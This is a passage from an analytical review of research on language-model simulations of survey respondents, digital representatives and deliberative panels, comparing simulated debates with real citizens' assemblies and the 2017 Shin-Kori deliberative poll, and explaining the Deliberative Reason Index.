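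The richer material also restored some of the disagreement missing from simulations based on profiles. The spread of answers was 87% of the human spread with interviews and surveys combined, up from 70% with demographics alone. The simulated people still held more ideologically consistent opinions than the real ones. Several of the researchers have since founded or taken a stake in companies that sell such simulations, but they designed the study and collected the data before that.

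Peng and colleagues got much weaker results from a similar idea. They built "digital twins" of real people by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions on topics such as personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They then ran 19 new studies with the same people, covering 164 outcomes that ranged from sharing a news article to applying for a job, and compared each person's answers with the twin's. They measured accuracy as one minus the average gap between the two answers, with the gap expressed as a fraction of the scale's length. The twins scored 0.748, personas with only demographics 0.746, the model with no information about the person 0.734, and random answers 0.629.

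The twins were somewhat better than demographic personas at telling people apart. The correlation between twins and their humans averaged about 0.20, against 0.15 for the personas. Peng and colleagues compare this to the correlation between height and intelligence. The twins' averages weren't very good either, and by their calculation were about as far off as the average of a random sample of ten people. Switching to newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not improve the results overall.

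The difference is probably due mainly to the questions. Park and colleagues predicted answers to a standard survey from interviews and surveys on many of the same subjects, such as work, religion and politics. Peng and colleagues often used new material that was less related to anything in the profile. Newer models may also explain part of the gap, since Park and colleagues found with Opus 5.5 that their best simulations were closer to the person than to the model's generic answer, whereas Peng's twins were closer to the generic answer. Either way, a simulation seems most reliable on subjects the person has already talked about. That is a problem for simulating deliberation, which is often about a proposal that people have not considered before.

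Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes a test on live political questions, for which the pollster built a twin of each of several thousand members of its panel. Pew gave Claude Opus 4.6 the member's demographics and voting record, 71 answers from an earlier survey, and observations about the person that another model had drawn from this data. The twins then took three surveys that the members had just taken, one question at a time and with their earlier answers in view. Across nearly 300 questions, the twins' results differed from the members' by 12 percentage points on average. On almost half of the questions, there was at least one answer that no twin chose.

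Some of the errors look like stereotypes. The twins' responses implied that 97% of Hispanic adults were likely to follow the World Cup, when the actual figure was 43%. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) describes other errors that came from events. President Trump's actual approval fell from 37% in January 2026 to 34% in April, but the twins' estimate was 46% both times. Pew also tried GPT-5.1 on some of the questions. GPT-5.1 made the public look more extreme than it is, while Opus made it look more moderate, so the choice of model alone could change the conclusion.

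Predicting groups directly, without simulating individuals, tends to work better. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that on unseen questions from survey series the model had trained on, about 4.5% of the predicted answers would have had to change to match the real distribution, compared with 5.6% if the national figure had been used instead. This is a good result, but most of the accuracy came from the similarity between groups within a country, which don't usually differ much.

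### Acting for someone in a group decision

Survey respondents don't need to react to anyone, but people making a decision together do. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes a stand-in for group decisions called a digital representative, a language model fitted to one real person so that it can speak or vote in that person's place.

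The study used records of 1,662 sessions in which three to five people in Britain considered a question such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. Each person wrote an opinion, and an AI mediator drafted a consensus statement from these opinions. Each person then wrote a critique of the draft, and the mediator revised it. The participants never saw one another's opinions or critiques.

The representative took over only the critique. It received the question, the person's opinion and the draft, sometimes with further details about the person, and wrote what the person might have said. The researchers fine-tuned two models for this, one with 1 billion parameters and one with 30 billion, on the opinions and critiques of 1,828 participants, and tested them on 462 others. The models therefore learned from other people how an opinion usually turns into a critique, and only the prompt gave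 them information about the person they represented.

One participant, discussing a wealth tax, agreed that some tax should be compulsory but warned that rich people would leave if it were too severe. The larger fine-tuned model produced nearly the same point, while the smaller one agreed with the draft and praised its nuance. The larger model's success is less surprising because the participant noted in the critique that they had said this earlier, presumably in the opinion that the model received.

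Jarrett and colleagues define a good representative by its effect on the group's outcome. If it takes a person's place, the group should reach an outcome worth as much to the participants, even if the representative doesn't reproduce the person's words. Formally, they take the largest difference in expected payoff between the real group and the group with representatives, across a class of decision procedures and ways of valuing outcomes. A smaller difference means better representation.

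The experiment used one procedure and a model that predicted how far each participant would agree with the final statement. When fine-tuned representatives wrote the critiques, predicted agreement fell little or not at all, even when they replaced the entire group. Untuned models did noticeably worse. The researchers acknowledge that the predictions are a substitute for asking people, and that human endorsement is the strongest test of a representative.

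Judging representatives by outcomes can miss the objections they leave out. Jarrett and colleagues noticed that the mediator tends to disregard critiques that are out of line with the rest. If it would have ignored a participant's objection anyway, a representative that omits the objection produces the same outcome and counts as a good representative. A test with one mediator doesn't guard against this, though their general definition partly does, because a class of procedures could include one that gives weight to outlying critiques. The participant might also reasonably care that somebody raised the objection, whether or not it changed the text.

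### Accuracy and authorisation

A digital representative could say exactly what a person would have said without having her authorisation to speak on her behalf. Accuracy doesn't confer that authority, just as an accurate election forecast can't cast anyone's vote. Authorisation doesn't require accuracy either, since the votes of members of parliament are valid even when most of their constituents disagree. Pew Research Center makes a similar point about surveys: AI may get better at imitating people's answers, but polling exists to ask real people about their views.

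A council's silicon sample might include an agent with the profile of the apprentice electrician in Leeds. She has not authorised the agent and cannot correct or withdraw it, so it cannot speak for her on the voting age, however accurate it is.

Giving an interview would not by itself change that. The participants in Park and colleagues' study agreed to academic research, and the terms of their consent rule out other uses. They did not appoint anybody to decide things for them. Gallup, the polling company, has also built agents from interviews with about 1,000 members of its panel. It says it will use them more widely only if they prove accurate, suit the purpose and come with a clear account of how it made the data. Those conditions are sensible for a survey, but if an agent is to speak for a panel member in a decision, one would also want that member's permission.

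The apprentice might instead approve a representative in advance. She reads some of its answers, thinks they sound like her, and authorises it to take part in her place, much as a shareholder appoints a proxy. Its vote can then count as hers if the rules of the meeting allow it. But she hasn't approved what it will say. In Jarrett's procedure, it comments on a draft written after she authorises it. If another participant makes a good argument and the representative changes its position, the apprentice hasn't changed her mind, because she hasn't heard the argument. She may be bound by the result, but she hasn't met Habermas's requirement that participants accept it for the same reasons.

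A person's views may also change after her digital representative is built. When Park's participants answered the same questions again just two weeks later, about a fifth of their answers had changed. A researcher can treat these changes as noise, and many of them probably are. In a vote, though, a person's latest answer should count, so a representative that perfectly reproduced an answer she had since changed would be wrong.

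Under a third arrangement, the representative drafts each statement and the apprentice can correct it before anyone else sees it. The accuracy of the drafts then matters less, since she can fix a bad one in a minute, before anyone attributes it to her. She can also answer for what goes out under her name, much as she could if an assistant wrote her letters. If she reads the replies too, they can persuade her.

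It only works if she reads the drafts. A system that sends a statement unless she objects within a day has in effect gone back to advance approval, and people who use it because they are busy are the most likely to miss the deadline. A fluent draft may also lead her to settle for something close to what she thinks. Checking every turn of a long discussion may save her little time compared with taking part herself. Jarrett and colleagues don't propose any of these arrangements for real decisions. They built their representatives for simulation, to help improve procedures before people use them, and say they don't advocate the representatives as substitutes for human accountability.

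### When the alternative is nobody

The case for stand-ins is strongest where the realistic alternative is to ask no one. Fewer people respond to surveys than used to, and according to AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, an article by a machine learning researcher, a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people costs tens of thousands of dollars. The GPT-3 side of Argyle's word-list study cost $29. The cheaper option is good enough for some purposes, such as forecasting demand for a product, which doesn't require shoppers' authorisation. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), one method's rankings of personal-care products by how much people would want to buy them reached about 90% of the reliability that humans achieve when asked twice. The same source cites a review of 25 studies that found mixed evidence, so a good result on one kind of question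 can't be assumed to carry over to others.

Better stand-ins cost more. Park's participants received $60 each for the interview and the first round of surveys, or about $63,000 for the whole sample. A council could use such interviews for many questions, but it would first have to reach the people, and then repeat the interviews as people and events changed.

Saving time may be a better argument for digital representatives than saving money. A citizens' assembly can take up several weekends, and a nurse on night shifts or a single parent may be unable to attend. They could benefit from a two-hour interview followed by drafts to correct on a phone, and refusing them this option because they should deliberate in person would leave them with no say. But it may work least well for the people who need it most. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were less accurate for people with lower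 incomes and less education. With interviews and surveys combined, Park and colleagues found gaps by income and education no larger than those in people's own consistency, so richer information may solve this problem for people who have time to provide it.

A model can also add a missing point of view without representing any particular person. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) describe a tool they built to transcribe a discussion live and generate comments from the perspective of absent stakeholders. They tried it in an assembly of 19 students on making their campus more sustainable. Participants and facilitators said it started new discussions and raised perspectives they hadn't thought of. They also found some of the comments too general, and worried that people would come to rely on AI to imagine how others see things.

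This requires much less of the model than representation does. If a simulated cleaner says that a new recycling scheme would lengthen her shift, the students can check whether it would, and one of them can defend the point, without anyone having to believe that a real cleaner would say it. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) objects that such tools assume a model can weigh trade-offs as a holder of the perspective would, and take others' replies into account. That assumption matters if the students negotiate with the simulated cleaner, or report afterwards that cleaners accepted the scheme. It matters much less if they treat the remark as a reason to find a real cleaner and ask. They could easily do that, but they couldn't ask the students who will be using the campus in 2060.

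## Simulated panels compared with a real deliberative poll

A simulated panel consists entirely of persona agents, unlike Fulay and Roy's assembly, where real students heard a few simulated comments. The agents debate a public question, and the people running the simulation look at what they said and which side they ended on. A real mini-public can take months to organise, but a program can produce a simulated one in minutes. Governments could therefore try out many more questions, provided the agents start with roughly the opinions people would and change them in roughly the same way.

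### How a simulated panel runs

Suppose a council wants to simulate a panel on lowering the voting age to 16. It writes a profile for each agent, such as a 17-year-old apprentice electrician or a retired teacher, perhaps with a life story invented by a language model. A program sends the model the first profile and the question, and asks for a few sentences. It adds this statement to a shared transcript, then sends the transcript and the second profile to the model and asks what this person says next. After every agent has had a turn, the program starts another round so that early speakers can respond to later ones. The same model normally writes every statement, and only the profile and transcript change between turns.

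Before the debate and after each round, the program also prompts every agent to state privately which side it favours. It keeps the answers out of the transcript so they can't influence the discussion. When researchers report that an agent changed sides, they mean that its private answer changed.

An early test of this set-up gave discouraging results. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 play Republicans and Democrats debating gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. They added a third agent with only the profile "You are an American", to show roughly what the model's default ratings were without a political identity. The agents rated how serious each problem was. The third agent's ratings hardly changed during the debates, while the partisans' ratings drifted towards them. On the three topics where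 the third agent leaned Democratic, the Republicans' ratings moved a long way.

The simulated partisans drifted in the same direction when the third agent was absent, and Republicans became more moderate even when they talked only to other Republicans. Real partisans tend to become more polarised when they talk with their own side, as Labour and Conservative supporters did after discussing government policy in an English experiment that Taubenfeld and colleagues cite.

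Taubenfeld and colleagues also retrained a small model, Mistral 7B, on 2,000 answers it had generated while playing a Republican. Agents with the same profiles as before, including Democrats, then rated climate change as less serious. The outcome of a debate therefore depended heavily on the underlying model's leanings, regardless of the agents' profiles. These models are now long out of date, but researchers still use much the same procedure.

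### Starting opinions

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, applied it to six models, most of them much newer: GPT-6-sol, GPT-6-luna and GPT-4.1-mini from OpenAI, Anthropic's Claude-Haiku-5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-flash. They argue that in a panel meant to represent a public, the agents' opinions must follow the same pattern across demographic groups as the population's, and the agents must respond to one another, so that the exchange affects what they conclude.

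To test the agents' opinions, Jang and colleagues used 640 profiles of fictional Koreans, four for each combination of sex, age band, education and region. Each agent answered eight policy questions from two national surveys, one on the environment and one on Korea's low birth rate. One question was whether the government should respond to the climate crisis first by preparing for floods and heat waves or by expanding renewable energy.

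With GPT-6-sol, the model the study used most, the agents' answers differed from those of real respondents by an average of 29 percentage points across demographic groups, and by at least 21 points in every group. Practically every agent preferred flexible working hours to higher parental-leave benefits, compared with 61% of real respondents. Only 11% of agents preferred tax breaks for families to cash support, compared with 56% of real respondents.

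The agents were no better at showing which groups were more in favour. Jang and colleagues made 110 comparisons between pairs of groups, such as men and women or younger and older people. The agents got the direction of the difference right in 49 cases, reversed it in 51 and showed no difference in 10. Even where the real groups were more than five points apart, the agents were right in 14 of 39 cases and wrong in 19.

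The question format does not seem to explain the gap. The agents had chosen between two positions, while the human respondents had mostly ranked longer lists of options, but the gap was about the same when the agents received the original questionnaire. Their answers to that questionnaire were also more alike than people's. On three of the environmental questions, two agents of the same sex, age band, education and region picked the same first and second choices 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real people matched in the same way.

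Longer profiles didn't help either. The average gap per question was 41 points with no profile, 30 with only demographic details, and 31 with a full life story. The life stories may have added so little because they were invented, whereas the interviews in Park and colleagues' study came from the people being simulated. The other five models had average gaps of 23 to 31 points.

### Debates and sealed monologues

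A panel that starts with the wrong opinions could still show how arguments change opinions. Jang and colleagues therefore had agents debate for three rounds in groups of six, with three on each side based on the agents' own survey answers. The debates covered seven of the eight questions, because too few GPT-6-sol agents took the minority side on the eighth.

The GPT-6-sol debates went well, judging by their transcripts. Two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored them on measures that researchers use for human discussions. The share of statements that responded to a specific earlier point rose from 70% in the first round to 94% in the third. The average agent gave 2.3 distinct reasons in its first statement and 4.1 over the whole debate, and about three quarters of the agents gave reasons for both sides. Between 35 and 50% of agents changed sides, and the even split became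 a clear majority on six of the seven questions.

Groups usually ended with the same majority regardless of where they started. On six of the seven questions, they finished close together whether they began unanimously on one side, unanimously on the other, or evenly split. In one case with GPT-6-luna, groups that had unanimously favoured improving the school curriculum ended up unanimously favouring more childcare support. A human group could do this if somebody thought of a very good argument during the meeting, but it would be surprising if it happened regularly.

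Jang and colleagues then reran the debates as a control they call a sealed monologue. Each agent still made three statements and answered the same private questions, but its transcript contained only its own statements. The groups' final answers were nearly the same as after the debates. On the climate question, an average of 5.95 out of six GPT-6-sol agents favoured preparing for floods and heat waves after a debate, and 6.00 did after monologues. In five of the six models, the average difference across all questions was within half an agent per group. For Qwen-3.8-flash, it may have been slightly larger.

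In this control, agents heard no objections but changed sides almost as often as in the debates, in 39 to 44% of cases depending on the model, compared with 41 to 50%. Random variation in the answers doesn't explain the pattern. When Jang and colleagues asked the private question again with no statements in between, 16% of GPT-6-sol's answers changed, but the groups stayed close to an even split. So most of the shift seems to come from generating statements about the question, rather than from being persuaded by other agents' objections.

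The other speakers did have some effect. Individual groups differed more between a debate and a monologue than between two runs of the same monologue. For GPT-6-sol, the extra difference was about a third of an agent per group, and most of it came from the one question on which its agents were closely divided, whether to tackle environmental problems with tougher penalties or voluntary efforts. Perhaps other speakers' arguments matter more when the model has no strong leaning of its own.

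Jang and colleagues' result shows that a simulated debate full of replies and changes of side can come out much as it would have if no member had heard the others. A panel in which one model plays all six members therefore seems open to much the same objection as Kant's solitary test. The result doesn't show how much of the change in a real mini-public depends on discussion, because people can also change their minds by thinking alone, and the study had no human monologues for comparison.

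One sentence in the prompt had a far larger effect on whether agents changed sides than the other speakers did. In some debates, Jang and colleagues added a line to each agent's first turn stating which side the agent supported. The share of GPT-6-sol agents that changed sides fell from about half to 1% or less, whether the line gave the agent's own survey answer or a side the researchers had assigned. The share also fell for every other model, though for one it was still 27%.

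The effect depended on the agent's own statements. When the researchers removed these from the transcript before asking the private question, many more agents changed sides, but removing an ally's statements made no difference. Jang and colleagues don't settle why. The model may be staying consistent with what it has already written, or treating the line as an instruction. In either case, whoever sets up the panel can largely decide how open-minded its members appear. A reader couldn't tell this from the transcripts, because debates where nobody changed sides scored at least as well on justification, respect and responding to others as those where nearly half the agents did.

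### The Shin-Kori poll

So far the comparison has been with people who answered a survey without deliberating. Jang and colleagues also compared simulated panels with a real deliberative poll, in which the organisers survey a sample of the public, give its members information and time to discuss it, and survey them again. South Korea held the poll in 2017 on whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. President Moon Jae-in had promised in his campaign to halt their construction.

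The committee in charge interviewed 20,006 people by phone, according to VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors*. According to Participedia, an online database of public participation projects, the committee invited 500 people to take part, and 471 of them voted. The participants received a 70-page sourcebook, in which each side wrote a chapter making its case, and met for three days in October.

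Of the 471 panel members, 59.5% voted to resume construction (Jung, 2017, *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project*). Kim Ji-hyung, the head of the committee, said many members in their twenties and thirties had changed their views. Moon accepted the recommendation and asked supporters of his election pledge to do the same, according to World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*.

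In their comparison, Jang and colleagues counted only people who chose a side. Among them, support for resuming construction was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after the panel had studied the materials, and 59.2% after the three-day session. Opinion on the panel changed more than these figures show, because the share of undecided members fell from 35.8% to 3.3% over the same period. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting from about 28% to 39%.

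Jang and colleagues based each agent on a respondent to the first phone survey. They selected 498 respondents who matched the panel on initial opinion, sex and age, and gave each agent its respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not the respondent's view on the reactors. The agents answered the survey, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again, and then debated in 83 groups of six. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction among those that chose a side.

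| | At the start | After reading | After the debate | After monologues | After a debate with the respondent's real answer stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 43.2 |
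| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 51.8 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 52.8 |

The agents' initial support ranged from 29% to 89%, and only Claude-Haiku-5.5's was close enough to the panel's that chance could explain the difference. The models were better at ranking groups than they had been on the eight policy questions. When two groups of real respondents differed by more than five points, the agents put them in the right order in 17 to 21 of the 21 comparisons. Knowing each respondent's party may have helped. But the agents' level of support within a group was still off by 10 to 32 points on average, depending on the model.

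Reading about both sides made the real panel slightly more favourable to the reactors, but it made the agents less favourable in five of the six models. After the debates, most agents in every model favoured halting construction, so a government that relied on any of the models would have received the opposite of its citizens' recommendation. Monologues again led to similar results, within nine points of the debates.

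Telling each agent which side its respondent had chosen brought the final figures closer to the real poll's, and five of the six models then produced a majority for resuming. This improvement came mostly from agents repeating the survey answers the researchers had given them. When the respondent's side conflicted with the view an agent had expressed after reading the summaries, the agent ended on the respondent's side in 88 to 100% of cases.

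All six models could correctly state what the real panel had recommended, so Jang and colleagues also checked whether historical information from training had affected the results. They repeated the test with an invented name for the power station and vaguer place names. No model's result moved more than two points closer to the real one, and three moved further away.

#### Who made the argument

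Another experiment tested whether it mattered who had supposedly made an argument. Each agent received an argument against the side it had taken after reading the summaries. The researchers kept the wording the same but presented the argument as the agent's own last statement, as an expert's, as another participant's, or without a label. With GPT-6-sol, 93% of agents switched sides when the argument was supposedly their own, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was attributed to an expert and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. In every model, fewer agents switched when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no label. Fewer also switched for a participant than for an expert in every model except Claude-Haiku-5.5.

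Habermas wanted only the reasons to count. Real people also fall short of this, often listening more to some speakers than others. But the very high figure for an agent's "own" argument probably has little to do with persuasion. The label implies that the agent has already started arguing for the other side, so its answer may just match that implied position, as it did when the researchers stated its position. The low figure for other participants is a bigger problem for a simulated panel, since everything its members hear during the discussion comes from other participants.

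#### How far the comparison goes

The simulated session lacked the real one's expert presentations, question-and-answer sessions and moderators, and the profiles gave only five facts about each person. A panel based on long interviews might start with more accurate opinions, but Jang and colleagues did not test one. They also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning for the debates, and several of the models are small and cheap, so stronger systems may do better. The committee didn't release individual answers from the later surveys, so the researchers could compare only overall results, not which people changed their minds.

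Thin profiles could explain the wrong starting opinions in the Shin-Kori test. They are a less convincing explanation for the monologue results, because the agents in the policy debates had full life stories and still ended up with nearly the same opinions whether they debated one another or reasoned alone.

The real poll is also an imperfect standard. The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) criticises it for allowing too little time and giving too little consideration to residents near the plant. Those residents are among the people Habermas would most want to hear from, since they would bear much of the harm from an accident. A simulation that matched the panel exactly would accurately forecast its recommendation but would still leave out some of the people the decision affects.

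### What defenders of simulation propose

The main academic proposals for simulated deliberation leave decisions to people. Rountree and Gastil (2026), in *The case for using generative AI to run deliberation simulations*, want it to support human judgment. One use they propose is training facilitators. A trainee could intervene in a simulated discussion, see how the speakers react, and try again with a different approach. They also propose using simulations for consultation when time is short. A health official facing a new virus could simulate a debate about quarantine and travel limits in minutes, then send a summary to the affected communities for comment.

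Rountree and Gastil reject using AI as a full substitute for human deliberation because decision-makers would be deferring blindly to a program. Yet they suggest that local governments short of money might use simulations in place of advisory mini-publics, which is hard to reconcile with that objection. They are also optimistic about realistic simulation, but leave comparisons with human deliberation to later research. The Shin-Kori test is such a comparison, and its results count much more against replacing a mini-public with a simulation than against using simulations to train facilitators. A trainee can practise calming an argument even if the simulated speakers hold the wrong mix of opinions, though the speakers would need to react to the trainee somewhat as people do. The health official's summary could be useful as a list of concerns, but it could mislead the official if they assumed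 its balance of opinion matched the public's.

Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2025), in *A replica for our democracies*, have a different purpose, to test the rules of deliberation. They propose building a "digital twin" of a whole deliberating community, whereas survey researchers have built twins of individuals. Organisers could use it to compare random selection with volunteers, one session with several, or active moderators with passive ones. Real experiments on these questions are slow, expensive and difficult to repeat. In a companion piece, *Testing Deliberative Democracy Through Digital Twins*, they stress that they don't want to replace real communities, and they recommend against copying individuals exactly, to protect privacy.

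Novelli and colleagues say that designers should calibrate a twin by simulating a past event and comparing the outcome with what happened. Jang's agents would have failed this check on the Shin-Kori poll. That failure doesn't rule out the proposed twins, which would be more complex than Jang's agents, combining several kinds of model and drawing on continually updated data about how people behave. But the monologue results suggest that if agents reach the same conclusion whether or not they hear each other, a test of two discussion formats may find no difference between them, even if the choice of format would matter a great deal to people.

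Jang and colleagues conclude that simulated participants shouldn't stand in for the public in policy decisions. They leave open a more modest use they call argument surfacing, which means running a simulated debate to collect arguments and perspectives for people to consider. Their agents gave varied reasons for both sides and added more as the debates went on. As with the simulated cleaner's remark, officials could check an argument no matter how few agents raised it, such as the claim that evacuation plans for the nearby cities of Busan and Ulsan were unrealistic.

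Using simulated panels to collect arguments has not been separately validated. Surveys record people's opinions but not their arguments, so Jang and colleagues could not tell whether their agents gave the reasons Koreans would give, or which reasons were missing. A panel may also be unnecessary for this purpose, since the monologues scored at least as well as the debates on how well the agents justified their views. Researchers could check by asking a single model for the best arguments on each side, comparing its list with the panel's, and then showing both lists to people living near the plant and asking what they would add.

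## Whether simulated panels reason together

People can give good reasons, stay polite and respond to each other's points without any of it affecting what they think. Political scientists encountered this problem in human groups long before anyone simulated a panel. Their best-known measure, the Discourse Quality Index, draws on Habermas's theory. Coders score transcripts on criteria such as how fully speakers justify their positions and how respectfully they treat other people's. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) object in *How Deliberation Happens* that a group can score well without effectively weighing the considerations that matter. For example, three members of a panel on votes at 16 might each make a well-argued speech, thank the others, and then rank the options exactly as they would have before the discussion. In an extreme case, the monologues of Jang and colleagues scored as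 well on justification as the debates did, although no agent giving a monologue heard another.

Agreement at the end of a meeting isn't good evidence of joint reasoning either, because some members may have given in to the majority. People with very different values may never agree, however well they argue. In *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006) proposed aiming for meta-consensus, a shared understanding of how considerations bear on the options. Members can reach it without agreeing on what to do. They might agree on which values are legitimate, which factual beliefs are credible, or which options deserve a hearing.

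Suppose the apprentice wants to lower the voting age and a pensioner doesn't. Both accept that it matters whether taxpayers have a say and whether voters have mature judgment, and that anyone who cares more about the first will lean towards a voting age of 16. They still disagree, but each can explain the other's position. *Intersubjective reasoning in political deliberation* (2019) describes such an understanding as a network of "if-then" links from considerations to preferences, which the group may never spell out in full. Habermas went further and wanted everyone to accept a norm for the same reasons. But a group could hardly reach that kind of agreement without something like meta-consensus, which researchers have a way to look for.

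### The Deliberative Reason Index

In *The Ends of Deliberation*, Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007) paired meta-consensus with what they called inter-subjective rationality. In a group that has it, any two members agree about the reasons about as much as they agree about what to do. The Deliberative Reason Index measures how closely a group fits this pattern.

Each member privately rates 20 to 40 statements about the issue and ranks a handful of policies, both before and after a forum. At a citizens' jury in Queensland on a rough road through the Daintree rainforest, the statements included "The most important use of the Bloomfield Track is for tourism", and the policies ranged from laying bitumen to closing the road. For every pair of members, researchers calculate one correlation between their ratings of the statements and another between their rankings of the policies. A correlation runs from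 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). The gap between the two correlations shows how far the pair's agreement on the policies differs from their agreement on the statements. *The Deliberative Deficit* uses a version of the index that equals 1 minus twice the average gap.

Here is a made-up panel of three on the voting age:

| Pair | Similarity of considerations | Similarity of preferences | Gap |
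|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentice and teacher | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Apprentice and pensioner | −0.7 | −0.9 | 0.2 |
| Teacher and pensioner | −0.3 | −0.5 | 0.2 |

The average gap is 0.2, so the index is 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. This is a fairly high score for a group in which the pensioner and the apprentice want nearly opposite things.

Now suppose all three panel members rank the policies identically, so every pair's preferences correlate at 1, but their considerations correlate at only 0.1. Each gap is 0.9, and the index is 1 − 2 × 0.9 = −0.8. The panel scores very badly despite its unanimity because its members reached the same ranking for largely unrelated reasons.

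Rawls might not have objected to a low score on the index. If the survey asked about people's religious and philosophical doctrines, an overlapping consensus would score lower because of differences that Rawls allowed. The index is closer to Habermas's view of agreement than to Rawls's, so whether a low score is a defect depends on the theory of legitimacy.

A high score can also mislead, because five copies of the same person would agree on everything and score 1 without any discussion. Researchers therefore also need to know how much the members differed at the start.

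For the Queensland jury, the index rose from −0.07, about what random answers would produce, to 0.49. Before deliberating, its 12 members shared many considerations but disagreed about the road. Niemeyer and colleagues attribute this disagreement to misleading claims by both environmental and development interests. Afterwards, the members' preferences matched their considerations much better. The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums in the study, by an average of about 0.11. It rose most where members had first spent time building trust and working out their own rules for discussion.

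Niemeyer and colleagues argue that conformity can't explain these gains. If members had simply adopted a popular option, their preferences would have converged without their considerations converging too, and the index would have fallen. In a study of policy on begging in Uppsala, Sweden, the index rose in two groups that deliberated but not in a control group that only took the surveys. But reading balanced information can also raise the index, and the researchers found it hard to separate that effect from the effect of discussion.

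The result also depends on the survey. Flechtner (2025), in *Automatic generation of DRI Statements*, notes that if the survey leaves out a consideration some members care about, their preferences may shift for no visible reason. Surveys differ between forums, and so do formulas. Kreia Umbelino and Veri (2026), in *deliberr*, provide a software package for the index that offers an original and an adjusted formula. Comparing changes on the same survey is therefore safer than comparing levels from different studies.

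### Groups of five agents

Flechtner (2026), in *Procedural Parity, Outcome Mismatch*, applied the index to groups of language models, and *The Deliberative Deficit* discusses the results at greater length. The study included 1,980 runs, each with five agents, on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had debated, such as climate policy, healthcare and the replacement of a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. It used GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Kimi-K2-Thinking, and tested some of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The 11 configurations included two mixed groups that combined models from different companies.

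In a third of the runs, the agents took the survey twice with no discussion in between. In another third, they received a short prompt to deliberate as members of a citizens' assembly. In the rest, they received a longer prompt with added instructions to give reasons, engage with other people's arguments, aim for the common good and avoid premature consensus. Discussions lasted two rounds, and each agent saw the whole transcript. Agents also saw their earlier answers when they took the second survey.

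Flechtner measured discourse quality with AQuA, a program that scores transcripts on about twenty features and combines the scores into a mark out of 4. The human figure for discourse quality comes from Europolis, a Europe-wide deliberative poll. The other human figures come from 407 members of the 12 assemblies. Diversity is the average distance between two members' survey answers.

| | People | Agents |
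|---|---|---|
| Discourse quality | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| Rise in the index | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Diversity before discussion | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Diversity after discussion | 17.6 | 6.8 |

The agents' figures in the last three rows are for the longer prompt. With the short prompt, the rise in the index was even smaller and could have been zero.

By this measure, the agents talked about as well as people did, but their reasons and preferences became aligned much less than people's did. The transcripts are consistent with this result. Agents acknowledged one another and built elaborate policy frameworks together, but they rarely defended incompatible positions. When they seemed to differ, they were usually filling in different parts of a shared position.

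The difference in the index is less certain than it looks in the table. With only 12 topics, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 0 to 0.08 for the agents and from 0.03 to 0.20 for people. The agents' result also varied a lot by topic, with the index rising by about 0.24 on the Fremantle bridge and falling on Swiss healthcare reform and begging in Uppsala. Flechtner thinks models do better on concrete local questions than on ethically contested ones. This is plausible, but the results for single topics are too weak to establish it.

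A small rise is also hard to interpret when the agents started out so alike, because they may have had little room to improve. Flechtner suggests that models trained on overlapping text already share the understanding that people have to build through discussion. Even a larger rise would not have proved that the agents learned from one another. The runs without discussion control for taking the survey twice, but not for writing about the question, and Jang and colleagues' monologues suggest that writing alone can account for most of a change in an agent's views. Repeating the study with monologues would help to settle this.

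The low starting diversity is partly due to the set-up. Nine of the 11 configurations used five copies of one model, with identical instructions and random variation in the output set to zero. The mixed groups are a better test of how much models differ, and they started at about 9.5, only half the human level.

*The Deliberative Deficit* relies heavily on the finding that the people converged while the agents drifted apart. But the agents' diversity grew by only about 4% with the longer prompt, and members who begin with nearly the same answers can't converge much further. Human groups don't always converge either. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports that deliberating groups converged on some issues and diverged on others, on measures based on the spread of opinion.

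That work also offers some evidence that people in a discussion listen to one another's reasons, which the simulated panels seem not to do. In one event with 617 people in 116 groups, the support that members expressed for a position strongly predicted how their group's opinion later shifted. The link was stronger when they justified their statements well, but not when their arguments were new. This is only a correlation, and people may voice support for a position they were already moving towards, but it is what one would expect if they were listening to one another's reasons.

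### Adding different viewpoints

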